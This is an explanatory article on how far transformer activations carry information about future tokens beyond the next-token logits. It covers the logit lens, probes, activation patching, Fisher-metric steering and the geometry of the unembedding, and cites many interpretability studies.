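# What transformer activations carry about future tokens that next-token logits do not show

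## What are the residual stream, logits and probes?

A transformer language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes a series of internal vectors, called activations, and turns the last one into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Interpretability researchers, who study what these networks compute internally, often need to know whether two activations have the same meaning. One method compares the next-token predictions that the activations produce and treats activations with similar predictions as similar in meaning. The main objection is that a next-token prediction covers only one token, while an activation may also affect what the model writes much later.

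Rhyming couplets are a simple example. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studies how models complete them. One of its prompts is the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break, and a suitable second line is "and hoped that dawn would end the night." If "pain" replaces "fright", the prediction right after the line break hardly needs to change, because "and" can open the second line either way. But the eighth token of that line has to change from "night" to something like "rain". Even if a model gives nearly the same next-token probabilities after both line breaks, its activations there may differ in a way that determines the rhyme. It is also possible that they don't, and that the model determines the rhyme only when it reaches the rhyming word, using the last word of the first line.

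### The residual stream

The model first splits its input into tokens, each of which occupies one position in the sequence. The split depends on the model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (*PatchLens*, 2026). The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which has 1,600 entries in the largest version of GPT-2. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that position.

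Every layer after that adds to the stream. A layer has two parts, an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the activation at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention block and $m_i^{\ell}$ that of the MLP. The activation at any layer is thus the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and what one layer writes stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it. They also found that the embeddings and the final readout into vocabulary scores mostly involve a small fraction of the stream's dimensions. That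 leaves room for content with little direct bearing on the next token, though room alone does not show that a model puts anything there.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head computes three vectors from the activations by multiplying them with learned matrices: a query $q_i$ at the position that reads, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ at every position that it can read from. The match between query and key sets how much the head takes from each position. Leaving out a scaling factor, the head computes

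$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The sums run only over $j \le i$, so a position can read only itself and earlier positions. In the couplet, a head at the word before the rhyme could form a query that matches the key at "fright" and so bring in the value stored there.

An activation in a middle layer can therefore affect the output by two routes. It feeds the remaining layers at its own position, which produce the prediction of the next token. It also supplies keys and values to attention heads at later positions, which affect the predictions there. The activation after the last layer has only the first route because no attention block follows it, so it can influence later text only through the token the model outputs.

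### From activation to prediction

To get a prediction, the model normalises the final-layer activation, which brings the vector to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result is one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$z_i = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_i^{L}), \qquad p_i(v) = \frac{\exp(z_{i,v})}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_{i,u})}.$$

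If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Real vocabularies are far larger. GPT-2's has 50,257 tokens, so each prediction is a list of 50,257 probabilities, nearly all of them tiny.

The model makes such a prediction at every position of a training text, and training lowers the sum of the errors. For a text $w_1, \dots, w_T$ the loss is

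$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t).$$

Each term in the training loss concerns one next token and is small when the model gave that token a high probability. But positions share their weights, and later positions use information from earlier ones, so training also adjusts the computation at one position for its effect on prediction errors at later positions.

### The logit lens

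A transformer's prediction comes from its last layer, but many of the activations researchers want to compare come from the middle layers. To get a prediction from a middle layer, they can run the remaining layers, or they can use the logit lens, which skips those layers and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix directly. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) applied the logit lens to GPT-2 and found that the middle layers already gave sensible predictions. After "GPT-3, an", early predictions for the next word included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", an early prediction was the ending "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". The predictions were usually close to the final one well before the last layer.

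The logit lens works because layers add to a shared vector and so tend to use the same coordinates, though they don't have to. A network could rotate its activations at every layer and still compute exactly the same output, but the lens would then return nonsense. On the Claude models studied in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the logit lens worked well in the late layers and became less reliable in earlier ones.

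nostalgebraist attached a caveat that bears directly on next-token comparisons: activations probably hold other information that no list of token scores can make plain, so that the lens gives "some of what is going on, not all of it". One of the post's own examples supports this. GPT-2 read a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began the phrase again, and it correctly predicted the second "plasma". Under the lens, however, the word ranked low at that position until the very last layers. The network had kept the word available for copying all along, and the predictions in the middle layers gave little sign of it.

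In a later experiment, described in *Verbalizable Representations*, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", inside "crookedly", the correct next token is "edly". The researchers read the activations there with the Jacobian lens, which uses an activation's average effect on outputs at its own and later positions. "Orange" ranked first over a range of layers, and "edly" replaced it only in the final layers. Someone who saw only the final prediction, which was routine copying, would have had no reason to think of fruit.

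### Linear probes

Both lenses report in vocabulary tokens. With a probe, a researcher can look for any property that comes with labelled examples. The researcher runs the model on many texts, stores the activations $h$ from one layer, and trains a small separate classifier to predict the property from them. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b),$$

where $g$ is typically a softmax and $W$ and $b$ are the only things that training changes. The language model itself stays as it was. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the technique.

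Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained a linear probe to predict Llama-3.1-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions before it began its reply. The model was told to write an explanation before its answer. When asked whether osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone, for example, it began "Osteoclasts are cells that", which fits either option, and gave its answer only at the end. The probe's input was the activation at the last token of the prompt, from layer 18 of 32. The probe beat chance on all eight question sets. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it matched the model's eventual answer 88% of the time, but it did much worse on several others, and its accuracy tended to fall as replies got longer.

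*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the difficulties of interpreting a probe's score. A probe can extract a good deal of information even from the activations of a randomised network, so its score needs a baseline. A probe may also memorise its training examples. To check for this, researchers can train it on a control task with random labels, which it can only learn by memorising, and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. The difference tends to be larger for linear probes than for more complex ones, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

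A probe can also succeed by detecting a different property from the one it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that actually relies on the identity of the word. Similarly, in the osteoclast question, if the model usually answers correctly, a probe that detects signs of the correct option will also predict the model's answer, whether or not the model has already selected that answer.

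### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to test whether an activation matters. They replace it during one run with the corresponding activation from another run and observe how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the one for "Rome" falls, that activation carries information about the landmark that the rest of the network uses. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where that information affects the output.

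The swap can only locate information that differs between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about a location, so the swap can't show where the model represents the language or the type of question. To locate the language, one would pair the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that overwriting a component may change little even when the model normally relies on it, because networks often contain backup components that can produce the answer without it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports experiments in which conclusions about the same kind of model changed with the metric and with the way the prompt was corrupted.

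### Three claims to keep apart

A researcher who says that an activation contains information about a token ten positions ahead may mean that the information can be decoded, that it goes beyond the next-token prediction, or that the model uses it. Each claim needs separate evidence.

Decodability is the weakest of these claims, and a probe that beats its baselines is enough to establish it. Decodability alone does not show that activations carry information about future tokens beyond what is in the next-token logits. A model about to write "Los" will probably write "Angeles" right after, so a probe could guess "Angeles" from the prediction of "Los" alone.

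Showing that an activation contains more information than the next-token prediction requires comparing the two, and the result depends on how much of the prediction the comparison includes. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What do your logits know?* by asking models that take both images and text whether a certain object was in a picture, and requiring a one-word reply. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B identified the object's colour with an accuracy of 0.85, where chance was 0.12. Accuracy was only 0.14 when the probe received the two highest logits, in practice those for "yes" and "no", but rose to 0.84 when it received a few dozen, about as many as the model has layers. The prediction therefore also contained the colour, spread over the logits of tokens that were never likely to be the answer, so a comparison with only the top few logits is weak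 evidence that an activation contains more than its next-token prediction.

Supporting the claim that a model uses information in an activation takes an intervention, because an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, raises this possibility about probing in general, and Ma and Rui's experiments with couplets suggest that it happens with rhymes. In the largest models they tested from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme word from the activation at the line break. They then replaced that activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of samples, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the replacement had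 almost no effect. Replacing the activation at the last word of the first line, such as "fright", did change the rhyme in those two models, so they took the rhyme from that word and made little use of the information the probe found at the line break.

Even a successful patch can be ambiguous, because if it changes the next token, everything the model writes afterwards may differ for that reason alone. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), which studies how long models retain their prompts, deals with the same problem by following both prompts with identical text, written independently of either. A strict test on the couplet would likewise patch only the activation at the line break, check that the next-token probabilities there stay the same, and feed the model the fixed words "and hoped that dawn would end the". If the model's next word then changes from "night" to "rain",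 the activation held something about the rhyme that the next-token prediction at the line break did not show, and the model used it.

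## Why measure meaning by the next-token predictions an activation produces?

Training rewards only good predictions, and nothing in it makes changes of equal length to an activation affect the model equally. Yet the simplest way to compare two activations is Euclidean distance, the length of the difference between them, which counts changes of the same length as equally large wherever they start and whichever way they point. Many steering methods, which change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, make the same assumption.

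Suppose we multiply every activation at one layer of a network by an invertible matrix and have the next layer first undo the multiplication. The altered network gives the same output as the original for every text, but if the matrix stretches one direction a hundredfold, activations that were close together may now be far apart. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, starts from the observation that a model's behaviour doesn't determine a coordinate system for its activations, so Euclidean distances between them partly reflect an arbitrary choice. Any distance that depends only on next-token probabilities is the same in both networks, because those probabilities are the same.

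An early experiment showed how unevenly models respond to steps of equal length. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a series of mixtures that moved in equal steps from one prompt's activation to the other's. The final-layer activation hardly changed at first, then jumped, then settled again. The change was gradual between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". On 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, the jump was steeper in larger models and later in training, and untrained models showed almost no jump. The experiment covered OLMo and Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they mention Gemma as an exception. They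 measured change in the final-layer activation rather than in the probabilities, but the logits followed a similar curve for the three unrelated pairs they checked.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that a geometry of representations should match how the model uses them to produce behaviour, so two representations are close if they lead to similar outputs. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) goes further and counts activations as semantically close if they yield nearly identical token distributions, however far apart they are in Euclidean distance.

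A next-token prediction also carries more information than the phrase suggests. The probabilities of unlikely tokens can carry additional information, such as the object's colour in the experiment with yes-or-no questions about pictures. Picozzi cites earlier work that reconstructed much of a prompt from the next-token distribution alone.

### Three next-token distances

To compare two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the vocabulary, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

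$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to tokens that $p$ considers likely. It isn't symmetric, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. The Fisher–Rao distance, $2\arccos\sum_v\sqrt{p(v)\,q(v)}$, is. What separates the three next-token distances in this field, however, is how they get from an activation $h$ to a distribution.

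The logit-lens distance compares the lens readouts of the two activations:

$$D_{\text{lens}}(h,h') = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)) \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h'))\big).$$

It takes little compute, but it leaves out everything the remaining layers would do, so it would largely have missed the second "plasma" in GPT-2's middle layers.

The full-run distance includes those layers. Let $p_h$ be the next-token distribution that the model produces when $h$ sits at a given layer and position and the rest of the network runs as usual. Then

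$$D_{\text{run}}(h,h') = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h'}).$$

The remaining layers also read from earlier positions, so the predictions depend on the surrounding text as well as the activation. If each activation stays in its own prompt, $p_h$ and $p_{h'}$ are the model's ordinary predictions, and the distance between them is the same at every layer. To compare the activations themselves, a researcher has to patch both into the same prompt.

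The local Fisher metric gives the full-run distance for very small changes. If $\delta$ is a small change to $h$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_h \,\|\, p_{h+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian of the remaining layers, a matrix of derivatives that turns a small change at $h$ into the resulting change in the normalised final activation. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly that change moves the probabilities. It is the covariance of the unembedding vectors $w_v$ (the rows of $W_U$) under the current prediction,

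$$H = \sum_v p_h(v)\,(w_v-\bar w)(w_v-\bar w)^\top, \qquad \bar w = \sum_v p_h(v)\,w_v .$$

If "night" and "rain" are the only plausible next tokens, $H$ gives almost no length to a change in the scores unless it raises one of those two relative to the other. Mathematicians call $G$ the pullback of the output metric, because it uses $J$ to apply that metric to changes at an earlier layer. The output metric is the Fisher–Rao metric. Chentsov proved that, up to scale, it is the only metric on probability distributions that stays the same under transformations that preserve statistical information.

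At the last layer, the lens and the full run give the same answer because no layers remain. Mabrok's formula, $W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W$, is another way of writing $H$. It contains no Jacobian, so at an earlier layer it would describe small steps under the logit lens. Picozzi compared the KL divergence predicted by the pullback metric with the measured divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, covering 11 models. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

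That accuracy holds only for small steps. Inside a stable region the output hardly changes, so the metric is small in every direction, including the one that leads to the jump. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) calls the pullback metric a natural geometry for activations and notes that two activations can be far apart in Euclidean distance but close under the metric, or the reverse. Its experiments do not compute the metric.

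### The geometry of a softmax

Park and colleagues work out what follows if the KL divergence is the right measure. They write $\lambda$ for the vector that enters the softmax, which in a language model is the normalised final-layer activation, and $\gamma_y$ for the unembedding vector of token $y$:

$$P_\lambda(y) = \exp\big(\lambda^\top\gamma_y - A(\lambda)\big), \qquad A(\lambda) = \log\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda^\top\gamma_{y'}).$$

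The function $A$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and its gradient $\nabla A(\lambda)$ is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the probabilities. Taking the logarithm of $P_\lambda(y)/P_{\lambda'}(y)$ and averaging it under $P_\lambda$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\lambda \,\|\, P_{\lambda'}) = A(\lambda') - A(\lambda) - \nabla A(\lambda)^\top(\lambda'-\lambda).$$

This is a Bregman divergence, the height of a convex function at $\lambda'$ above its tangent at $\lambda$. Two steps of the same Euclidean length can have different divergences. For example, suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens and $\lambda$ is a single number, with $\gamma = 1$ for "night" and $\gamma = 0$ for "rain". A step from 0 to 2 raises the probability of "night" from 0.50 to 0.88, and the divergence is 0.43. A step from 4 to 6 raises it from 0.982 to 0.998, and the divergence is only 0.02.

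The gradient also gives each distribution a second set of coordinates, the dual coordinates $\phi(\lambda) = \nabla A(\lambda)$, in addition to its primal coordinates $\lambda$. In the example with two tokens, $\phi$ is the probability of "night". The two sets of coordinates can give different midpoints between the same two activations. Suppose one context predicts "Paris", another predicts "Berlin", and both give some probability to "the". At the midpoint in primal coordinates, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its two original probabilities. This favors tokens the contexts share, so "the" gains probability and both cities lose it. At the midpoint in dual coordinates, the prediction is roughly the average of the two, which keeps tokens that either context allows, including both cities. A flat geometry can't represent both midpoints because it has only one.

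Park and colleagues apply this to steering. Suppose a linear probe $\beta$ detects a binary concept, such as male versus female, through $P(\text{female}\mid\lambda) = \sigma(\beta^\top\lambda + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The usual method adds a multiple of $\beta$ to $\lambda$. They object that $\beta$ is a tool for measuring $\lambda$, not a displacement of it, and that the two are interchangeable only in Euclidean geometry. Dual steering adds the probe in dual coordinates instead:

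$$\phi(\lambda_t) = \phi(\lambda_0) + t\beta .$$

Among all vectors $\lambda$ with the same probe score $\beta^\top\lambda = c$, dual steering reaches the one whose predictions diverge least from those of $\lambda_0$, if such a vector exists. The gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\lambda_0}\|P_\lambda)$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $\phi(\lambda)-\phi(\lambda_0)$, and at a constrained minimum it must be a multiple of $\beta$, which is the equation for dual steering.

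Dual steering is also guaranteed to change unrelated predictions as little as possible, provided that the predictions split cleanly into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. For example, after "He is my", a change from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. The guarantee also requires the probe to give the right concept probability for every vector with the same score, including vectors far from its training data. Park and colleagues call this requirement stringent, and they accept that real predictions may not split so cleanly.

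In practice they move in small steps $\Delta\lambda$ that solve $(\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda] + \alpha I)\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\beta$. They add $\alpha I$ because the covariance is close to zero in most directions when the model's prediction is confident. For example, if the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains no direction that leads to "mother".

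They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B with contexts from a large web-text collection and concepts such as a verb's third-person form or English versus French. One context ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Euclidean steering eventually made the same shift, but along the way it gave substantial probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". Across concepts, dual steering better preserved the total probability of the relevant word pairs, the distribution over all other tokens, and the ranking of those other tokens. Euclidean steering sometimes did about as well on the first two measures, mainly when the probe was the mean difference between the two groups of activations, but it could still change the ranking.

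### Steering at earlier layers

Park and colleagues worked at the last layer, whereas most steering takes place in the middle of the network. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the approach with the pullback metric. They carry the probe back to the earlier layer as $q = J^\top\beta$ and look for the change $\delta$ that raises the concept score by a set amount $\rho$ while moving the prediction least:

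$$\delta^\star = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{+} q}\,G^{+}q ,$$

where $G^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $G$, a substitute for the inverse when $G$ has none. If $G$ is the identity matrix, so that all directions cost the same, this becomes an ordinary step along $q$.

The test used three verb changes (run to runs, running and ran). At each layer they tried 100 contexts on Qwen3-8B, and half as many on each of the other two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues steered the model in each context until the concept reached a fixed probability, then measured how far the distribution over all other tokens had moved. They compared FishBack with established methods such as CAA and ActAdd, which add a fixed vector derived from contrasting prompts, and with a version of FishBack with a flat metric. The table gives the median ratio of the other method's side effects to FishBack's, so values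 above 1 favour FishBack.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| FishBack with a flat metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

Only the last row isolates the effect of the geometry, and its gain on GPT-2 is modest. Results varied widely from case to case, and CAA did better than FishBack in about three cases in ten on each model. The 8B figures cover only early and middle layers. At the deepest layers tested in those models, the advantage over the flat metric was no longer significant.

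In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) derive their geometry from naturally occurring activations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each answer they averaged the activations at layer 28, then drew a smooth curve through the averages, which formed a loop for weekdays. They did the same with the output distributions. Steering in a straight line from one day to another made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, while steering along the activation curve moved it through the days in order. Over four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along the straight line.

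*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in Llama-3.2-1B, which had to infer a normal distribution from a list of sampled numbers. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the distribution far too broad by the time the mean reached 500. Steering along the curve largely kept the original width.

Wurgaft and colleagues' results somewhat weaken the complaint about Euclidean distance. Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for letters and ages. For straight lines, the correlations were 0.89, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.36. The team measured length along the activation curve by adding up small Euclidean steps. So although a network's coordinates could in principle be scrambled, Euclidean length worked well in this network, at least for these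 concepts, as long as the path stayed among activations that the model produces.

These gains provide only limited evidence about meaning. The researchers judged success by next-token distributions, and dual steering and FishBack minimise changes in those same distributions. The results show that the geometry is useful for controlling the next prediction, but not whether two activations that produce the same prediction match in any other way. The weekday questions can't test this either, because their answer is itself the next token.

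### Agreement between models

Next-token distances can also be used to compare models with different architectures and vocabularies. In a September 2026 preprint, Picozzi gave the same 200 sentence openings from Wikipedia to ten models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers, recurrent models and state-space models. For each model, he computed the Fisher–Rao distance between the next-token distributions of every pair of openings, then checked whether the models ranked the pairs in the same order. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. With cosine distances between activations, it was 0.62 for middle layers and 0.61 for the last layer.

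Some of this agreement is expected, because models that predict the same language well must give similar predictions. Picozzi derives the convergence from predictive accuracy. The high correlation shows that output distances are a stable basis for comparing models, but it would also appear if all ten models left out the same aspects of meaning.

His comparison with an independent measure of meaning is more informative. He averaged the models' rankings and compared the result with distances from a sentence encoder, a network trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The two were correlated on all three sets of prompts. The correlation was highest, at 0.44, on prompts whose next token answers a factual question, but it fell to 0.23 after he controlled for surface features of the text. Next-token distances therefore reflect meaning to some extent, and do so best when the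 next token expresses what the prompt is about.

Picozzi also predicted how much more a Euclidean step would disturb other outputs than a pullback-metric step with the same intended effect. Over 3,515 measurements on 11 models, the median ratio of the pullback step's measured advantage to its predicted advantage was 0.967. The prediction was less accurate for larger interventions, with the ratio, averaged over models, falling from 0.918 for the smallest to 0.755 for the largest.

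### How far the argument reaches

Park and colleagues claim their geometry only for vectors that directly define a softmax, and leave intermediate layers to future work. For those vectors, the case for measuring meaning by next-token predictions is very strong, because a final activation affects later text only through the output token. If two final activations give the same next-token distribution, swapping one for the other doesn't affect anything the model writes afterward.

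The objection applies when someone uses the measure at an earlier layer, or treats it as a full account of meaning, as Mabrok does. The Jacobian in the pullback metric includes an activation's effect on the next-token prediction but omits its effect on later predictions through keys and values, so $G$ can assign zero length to a change that alters those later predictions.

The steering methods handle such directions by reintroducing Euclidean length. If several changes move the next-token prediction equally little, FishBack's formula selects the shortest. Picozzi adds to $G$ a small multiple of a reference metric, which is the identity matrix in the models' original coordinates. When he changed the coordinates but kept the identity matrix as the reference, the steering direction changed substantially.

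Wang and colleagues estimated how many directions effectively contribute to the pullback metric in GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries. The median was between 2% and 17% of that number, depending on the layer. Along most other directions, an activation can move a long way while the distance under the metric stays almost zero, even if the move changes the keys and values that later positions use.

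## How can two activations give the same next-token logits and still differ?

Two different middle-layer activations can give the same next-token logits if later layers remove the part that differs before the model makes its prediction. By then, attention heads at later positions may already have used that part. At the last layer, different activations mostly give different logits, because the unembedding matrix turns an activation's few hundred or few thousand entries into tens of thousands of logits, which are usually enough to determine every entry.

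### The final layer

Let $u$ and $u'$ be two normalised final-layer activations in one model, and suppose they give the same next-token distribution. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{softmax}(W_U u) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U u')\\
&\Rightarrow\; W_U(u-u') = c\,\mathbf{1} \quad\text{for some number } c\\
&\Rightarrow\; u = u'.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, follows because two logit vectors give the same softmax output exactly when they differ by a constant added to every logit. The third line requires that no direction raise all logits by the same amount, which means $W_U$ must have full column rank after we subtract its average row from every row. In GPT-2 Small, a direction that broke this condition would have to satisfy 50,256 equations in 768 unknowns. In models whose normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries, the condition only has to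 cover vectors that this step can produce. The dual coordinates of Park and colleagues rely on the same condition, because their function $A$ is strictly convex only if no direction shifts every logit equally.

The argument applies to normalised activations. Two raw activations that differ only in length can give the same prediction, but no other part of the model uses them, so the difference has no effect.

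The activation can even be computed from the probabilities. If $w_v$ is the unembedding vector of token $v$ and $r$ is any reference token, then

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(r)} = (w_v-w_r)^\top u ,$$

so as many suitable tokens as $u$ has entries are enough to solve for $u$. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use this to compress predictions without loss. They estimate that about 4,600 log-probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo could replace the full 100,277. Given enough numerical precision, then, a linear probe on the normalised final activation can't find anything that a linear probe on the log-probabilities would miss. Any claim that an activation contains more than its full next-token prediction has to concern an earlier layer.

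### Logit distance between two models

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove a related result about pairs of models. If two models with final activations of the same size give identical predictions for every input, and one of them uses all the dimensions of its final layer, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. Trained models never agree exactly, so Nielsen and colleagues also ask what happens when they nearly agree. They define

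$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert z(x)-z'(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $z(x)$ and $z'(x)$ are the two models' logits for input $x$, shifted to average zero. They prove that a small logit distance forces the final activations to be close to linearly related. The bound has the form $C\,d_{\text{logit}}/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of matrices built from differences between unembedding vectors. A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches different directions, so the guarantee weakens if the unembedding barely responds to some direction.

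KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. A small logit distance implies a small KL divergence, but the reverse holds only if every token has at least some probability $\tau$, and then only as

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}} .$$

With GPT-2's vocabulary, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,257, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is more than 23 million.

Nielsen and colleagues trained student networks to imitate a teacher's predictions, some by minimising KL divergence and others by minimising squared logit distance. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 48% and 49%. To compare final activations, they transformed the student's activations with linear maps built from the two models' unembedding vectors. They then measured the remaining distance to the teacher's activations, averaged over the possible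 maps. This dissimilarity was 87.6 for the KL students and 0.66 for the logit students. On pictures of birds, linear probes recovered attributes such as crest colour from the KL students barely better than chance. The bird comparison isn't entirely clean, because the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence. None of the experiments used language models.

Their distance averages over inputs and compares two models, so it doesn't measure how far apart two activations in one model are. For two activations the corresponding bound is simpler. If $\tilde W$ is the unembedding matrix with its average row subtracted and $\sigma_{\min}$ is now its smallest singular value, then

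$$\sigma_{\min}\lVert u-u'\rVert \le \lVert \tilde W(u-u')\rVert .$$

Equal logits still force equal activations, but if $\sigma_{\min}$ is tiny, nearly equal logits allow a large difference.

### What nearly equal predictions can hide

Real unembedding matrices have directions with tiny singular values. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop sharply to near zero around the 755th of 768. It calls the remaining directions an effective null space and describes neurons that write almost exclusively there. These neurons make the activation longer without directly changing the logits. The final normalisation then shrinks everything else in the activation, which brings the logits closer together and makes the model less confident.

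*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows that predictions often depend considerably on these directions in other ways. In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the final activation's component in them with its average over other documents. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, yet on average it changed the prediction several times as much. A minority of documents accounts for much of this average effect. Depending on the model, the total change in prediction exceeded that of random changes in only 47 to 68% of documents.

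The reason is that logit distance and KL divergence weight tokens differently. For a small change $\delta z$ to the logits, and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

$$\lVert\delta z\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{s<t}(\delta z_s-\delta z_t)^2, \qquad
D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s<t}p_s\,p_t\,(\delta z_s-\delta z_t)^2 ,$$

again with the logits shifted to average zero. Logit distance counts all pairs of tokens equally, and nearly all of them involve tokens that the model would never choose. KL divergence counts almost only pairs of plausible tokens. In Xu's example, a model splits its prediction after "She poured the milk into the" evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one logit by 0.4 and lowering the other by 0.4 gives a squared logit distance of 0.32 and a KL divergence of about 0.08. The same change to two very unlikely tokens gives the same logit distance and a KL divergence of almost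 zero. Xu found that a large share of the difference between the two most likely tokens lies along the smallest singular directions, so a small movement there can decide between them.

KL divergence has the opposite weakness, since changes to unlikely tokens barely affect it. If a token has a probability of one in a million and its logit rises by 5, its probability is multiplied by about 148, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00014. Two final activations can therefore have a KL divergence near zero and still give unlikely tokens probabilities that differ by a large factor.

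A difference between final activations that leaves the next-token logits unchanged hardly matters for the text the model goes on to write, because a final activation affects that text only through the next token. When one final activation is swapped for another, the KL divergence between the distributions over whole continuations equals the divergence for the next token alone. The difference matters more for understanding what information a prediction contains.

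### Recovering prompts from a prediction

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured how much information about earlier text next-token predictions contain. They took 100 Wikipedia texts, replaced one word near the beginning of each with a synonym, and compared the model's predictions at increasing distances from the change. The KL divergence could fall to zero while many bits of the stored probabilities still differed. Because those differences might not be usable, they also trained a second network to reconstruct a prompt from a single next-token distribution. It learned from a collection of 2.33 million instructions. One that it reconstructed word for word was "What are the benefits of practicing mindfulness meditation?"

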